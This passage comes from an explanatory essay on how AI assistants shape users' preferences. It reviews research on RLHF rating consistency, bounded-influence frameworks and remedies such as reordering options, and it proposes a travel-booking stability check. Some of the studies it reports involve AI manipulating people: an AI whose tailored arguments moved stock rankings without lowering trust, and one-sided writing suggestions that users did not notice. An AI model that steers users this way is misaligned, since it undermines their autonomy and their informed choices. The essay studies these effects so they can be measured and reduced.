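Saracay and colleagues could reply that a plain question isn't neutral either. The student who wanted unfurnished housing said "apartment" only because a search tool asked her to choose a type. Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and say it isn't bad in itself. But some influence is larger, faster or more self-serving than the rest, and user satisfaction doesn't show which kind occurred.

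The two papers therefore disagree more about how to judge the result than about teaching users. COSHOP fixes the right item in advance, but nobody can do that for a real buyer with no views about boots. A fair evaluation needs a standard that the assistant did not shape, such as whether the boots caused blisters or stayed within a budget the buyer set beforehand. These standards are harder to find for matters of taste, such as whether an evening by the sea is worth arriving a day later.

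### Answers that may not express a preference

An assistant can't tell whether it changed a user's preference unless it knows whether the user already had one. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers who train AI systems on people's ratings rarely check whether those people had a preference. The paper sorts responses into four categories, which the table applies to the traveller.

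| Category | What it is | Flight example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer from someone with no view, who may want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant | Choosing between two unfamiliar airlines because the assistant asked | Ignore it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Choosing an overnight stop after seeing a photo of the hotel | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
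| Measurement artifact | An answer that reflects a problem with the task | Choosing a flight after misreading its arrival date | Fix the question or screen out careless answers |
| Genuine preference | An attitude that reflects the person's values or tastes, even if it isn't fully settled | Avoiding overnight stops on every trip | Use it |

Researchers have proposed four tests of consistency. Asking the same question later can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Changing the order of the options can show that people are taking the first acceptable one. The last test compares answers to several questions about the same value. None of these tests reveals that people understand a question differently. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will be consistent. Researchers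 have to examine how people interpret the word to detect the difference.

In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant had given the same answer to the same message scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. That reply could seem balanced or evasive.

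These figures cover only conflicting ratings, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The categories also depend partly on content. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a greeting gives people no basis for a preference, which makes conflicting ratings of a greeting non-attitudes almost by definition. PRISM participants also rated up to four opening answers together, so the greeting may have scored 10 beside better answers and 100 beside worse ones.

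The rewording test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. When two requests had the same meaning, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request about disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. All 281 comparisons came from just three pairs of requests, so the percentage could be quite different for other requests.

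Inconsistent raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results rather than averaging out. But part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come from how people use the scale, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better AI system.

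An assistant could apply the same four tests to one user's answers. But a stable answer doesn't show where the preference came from, and a preference that an assistant planted a year ago could pass all four.

### Treating preferences as something that changes

Kanwal and Tran start from the claims that preferences have layers, change over time and form through interaction. The layers are short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A traveller may want to sleep tonight, need to reach a meeting, think of themselves as frugal and care about seeing their family. An assistant that learns only from what the traveller clicks tonight may miss the other three layers.

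Their model describes the situation at step $t$ by the state of the world $x_t$, the person's preferences $\theta_t$ and their beliefs $b_t$. The system takes an action $a_t$ and presents it in a certain way, $m_t$. The next situation depends on all five:

$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t)$$

Most methods for learning preferences treat the person's preferences $\theta$ as fixed. Here, the system can change them by recommending an itinerary, listing it first, or calling its layover a "stopover". The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing over the whole sequence, subject to five constraints.

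| Constraint | Requirement | A possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers within a limit | Tempting someone who is saving for a house with upgrades |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back, should not strongly prefer an available alternative | Booking a stop that the traveller later regrets |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far and how fast preferences move from a baseline | Turning a budget traveller into a luxury traveller within a month |
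| Epistemic integrity | Don't increase factual errors that affect preferences | Leaving the traveller with the false belief that most connections fail |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when the person's preferences are less certain | Buying a nonrefundable ticket for someone who is undecided |

For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

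$$\Delta_\theta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The distance $d$ between the two expected sets of preferences must stay under a limit at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. The result depends heavily on the baseline, which for a travel assistant could be no assistant or a good human travel agent. Kanwal and Tran say the choice depends on context, and that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Because the formula compares averages, it can miss changes that cancel out, as GATE's check can.

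An earlier proposal by Carroll and colleagues, which Kanwal and Tran discuss, allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person might hold. Doing nothing always qualifies, so an assistant following this rule would often do nothing. Kanwal and Tran allow some influence instead, but somebody has to decide how much. They leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open, and they report no experiments. Their framework is more useful for deciding what to measure than as a procedure an assistant could follow today.

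### Three criteria and where they fail

One possible criterion is that the user would endorse the change after learning how the assistant chose the options. But the assistant may already have altered the preferences the user relies on to judge the change. A traveller who has come to love hotel stopovers may hear about the commission and say, "I'm glad you showed me." Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement has the same problem, because it uses the preferences the person holds at the end.

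Noticing influence may not stop it either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three anonymised stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and then ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's background and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and rankings moved further towards the AI's. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but their ratings of the AI's correctness and their trust in it did not detectably differ. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that an assistant did not influence someone's decision.

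An assistant that asks permission before influencing a user's preferences wouldn't have to rely on a judgment it has already influenced. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from learning or experience they chose, while manipulation happens without their permission. One proposal is for the assistant to ask, "Would you like me to suggest kinds of trip you haven't mentioned?" A general yes wouldn't permit every way of making the suggestion.

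A more testable criterion is whether the preference stays the same when the options change, but this can give the wrong answer. If an assistant falsely claims that an airline loses one bag in five, the traveller may avoid that airline in every list, so a preference based on a lie would pass. Someone whose employer queries the most expensive flight on any list may sensibly pick the middle fare, but that preference would fail because their choice changes with the list.

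The last criterion is that the influence came through relevant information. It would rule out the lie about lost bags and the effect of list order, but allow a selection of true facts. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people writing about social media with an AI that made one-sided suggestions. One participant planned to write mostly about the benefits, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants generally felt in control, which may have hidden how much the AI affected their choice of ideas. The criterion can also be too strict. A traveller might start to like the idea of a beach after seeing a photograph that tells them nothing new, and that may be fine.

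A developer can use the criteria together because they fail in different cases. Showing a different set may reveal that the first was one-sided, and checking the facts may expose a lie that changing the set would not. A lasting preference based on accurate but selective facts could still meet all three criteria if the user never encounters the missing facts. For an expensive or irreversible decision, the assistant should therefore look for the strongest argument against the option the user is leaning towards.

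### Asking first, changing the set and accepting "none of these"

The assistant can ask for the user's view before showing anything. The user has to answer only one question, and the assistant can compare later choices with that answer. People can still be influenced after giving their view. Everyone in the stock experiment ranked the stocks first, and the AI still affected their choices. Because every group did this, the experiment can't show whether ranking first reduced the AI's effect. Asking first could also create a preference, as it did for the student who answered "apartment", so "I don't have a view yet" should be an acceptable answer.

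Randomising the order of options takes no effort from the user, but it removes useful information if the best match would otherwise come first. The assistant can keep that information by labelling its recommendation, though the label also influences the user. Showing a second, different set of options gives the user more to read. Using either method to protect users from unwanted shifts is a proposal that still needs testing with real tasks.

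A "none of these" button lets users reject a bad set of options, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the set or whether they have a preference. The assistant should offer "no preference" as a separate answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

Suppose an assistant asks 100 travellers to choose between an overnight stop and a short connection. Of these, 45 prefer the overnight stop, 15 prefer the short connection, and 40 have no preference and pick whichever option comes first. If they must choose, 85 pick the overnight stop when it is first and 45 when it is second. If the assistant also offers a "no preference" answer and people use it honestly, the result is 45, 15 and 40 in either order. However, some people with a mild preference would probably choose "no preference" to save effort, so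 the assistant would learn less about them.

### Rough examples

Showing rough examples might stop users from settling on the first polished one. Lin, Kittur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inkspire*, a tool for product designers. Designers from a car company had told them that AI-generated images looked "too complete" to build on. Inkspire turns each generated image into a simple line drawing and places it under the designer's canvas. The designer can trace a line or draw a different one, and the tool generates a new image after every stroke.

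Twelve people, half of them professional designers, each designed a lamp and a chair, using Inkspire for one and a version of ControlNet for the other. ControlNet is an existing tool that generates an image from a full sketch and a written prompt. On a seven-point scale, participants rated Inkspire 5.8 for exploration and ControlNet 3.8. For inspiration, the ratings were 5.9 and 4.0. Both differences were statistically significant.

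The study can't show how much the rough drawings contributed, because Inkspire also suggested analogies, such as a tortoise for a "protective" car, and generated images automatically. Participants still saw the polished images beside the canvas, so the experiment didn't test rough examples on their own. It measured how participants felt about exploring, not whether their preferences depended less on the first image. Rough examples also leave out information. Users can't tell from a line drawing of a chair whether they like the fabric, and someone on a budget can't judge a rough itinerary without prices.

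### Writing a reason before accepting

*Think Before You Accept*, by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), provides better evidence for a different remedy. Students in a data science course drafted a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers designed four of the suggestions to be flawed, including one based on an invented theory. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The main comparison included 129 students.

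| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 2.0 minutes | 4.9 minutes |

The drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions was statistically significant, but the small rise for sound ones was not. Each suggestion took roughly 22 seconds longer. Deciding on each suggestion separately didn't seem to help on its own, since 32% of students in a third group accepted everything when a single click allowed it.

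Many of the reasons were shallow, such as "worth adding". Only 14 students who rejected the invented theory questioned whether it was true, and others rejected it because it didn't support their argument. Tao and colleagues can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time, and being asked for a reason may have made students suspicious. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see.

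The researchers could identify the faults in these suggestions in advance, but a preference for an overnight stop isn't a mistake in the same sense. Writing a reason might help the traveller notice that they only liked the photograph, but it might also make them more committed to a choice they had barely considered. Some people in Wu's choice blindness experiment wrote convincing reasons for answers they had rejected. An assistant should therefore ask for a written reason only when the decision is important, and should also ask what would change the user's mind, though that extra question is untested.

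Telling users about the system's leanings takes less effort. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested this and reports that people relied less on an AI when they were shown its values before writing with it. This is not always an improvement, because people may also reject the AI's good suggestions.

### Running one flight request twice

The following stability check is a proposal. The traveller asks for a cheap flight from Melbourne to Washington. The assistant asks whether they have a view on overnight stops, and they say, "Not really." It then shows the first set of flights below. Before buying anything, it shows the second set, which has similar trade-offs but a different first option. The prices and times are made up.

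| Position | First set, via Los Angeles | Second set, via San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overnight stop with a hotel, 40 hours, $1,180 | Short connection, 25 hours, $1,250 |
| 2 | Short connection, 24 hours, $1,240 | Twelve-hour daytime wait, 33 hours, $1,100 |
| 3 | Twelve-hour daytime wait, 33 hours, $1,090 | Overnight stop with a hotel, 41 hours, $1,190 |

Suppose the traveller picks the overnight stop from the first set. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that they prefer overnight stops wherever they appear in the list, and a 40% chance that they took the first option because it was first. Someone who prefers overnight stops would pick the overnight stop again 90% of the time, and someone influenced by the order would do so 10% of the time.

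If the traveller picks the overnight stop again, the probability that they prefer it regardless of order rises to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1}\approx 93\%$$

The assistant can then offer to book it, but should record the preference as new because the traveller had no view at the start. They may have repeated the choice just to be consistent, or the first set may still have been influencing them.

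If they pick the short connection instead, the probability falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%. The assistant shouldn't save a rule about overnight stops or silently treat the latest choice as the right one. It can say, "You picked the first flight both times. Is arriving earlier worth about $60 to you, or would you rather have a night in a hotel?" The traveller may have changed their mind for a good reason, such as remembering a meeting. If they still have no preference, the assistant can point out the twelve-hour wait and then suggest the cheapest flight, as they originally requested.

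The check is worth running only when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds the effort of checking. If half of the people who follow the order would regret the overnight stop, and a bad nonrefundable ticket loses the traveller $200, the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 200 = $40. That is more than the effort of reading three more itineraries, which might be worth $15 to the traveller. If the traveller could cancel and rebook for $15 worth of trouble, the expected loss would be only $3, and the assistant should skip the check.

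Both sets contain the same three kinds of itinerary, so this checks only the effect of order. Checking the effect of the selection would require a different mix in the second set, such as two short connections and one overnight stop. The traveller also sees the second set after the first, so the two runs are never completely independent. Randomising the order across many travellers, as in the trial proposed earlier, would measure the effect of order more cleanly, but it wouldn't show which travellers were influenced.
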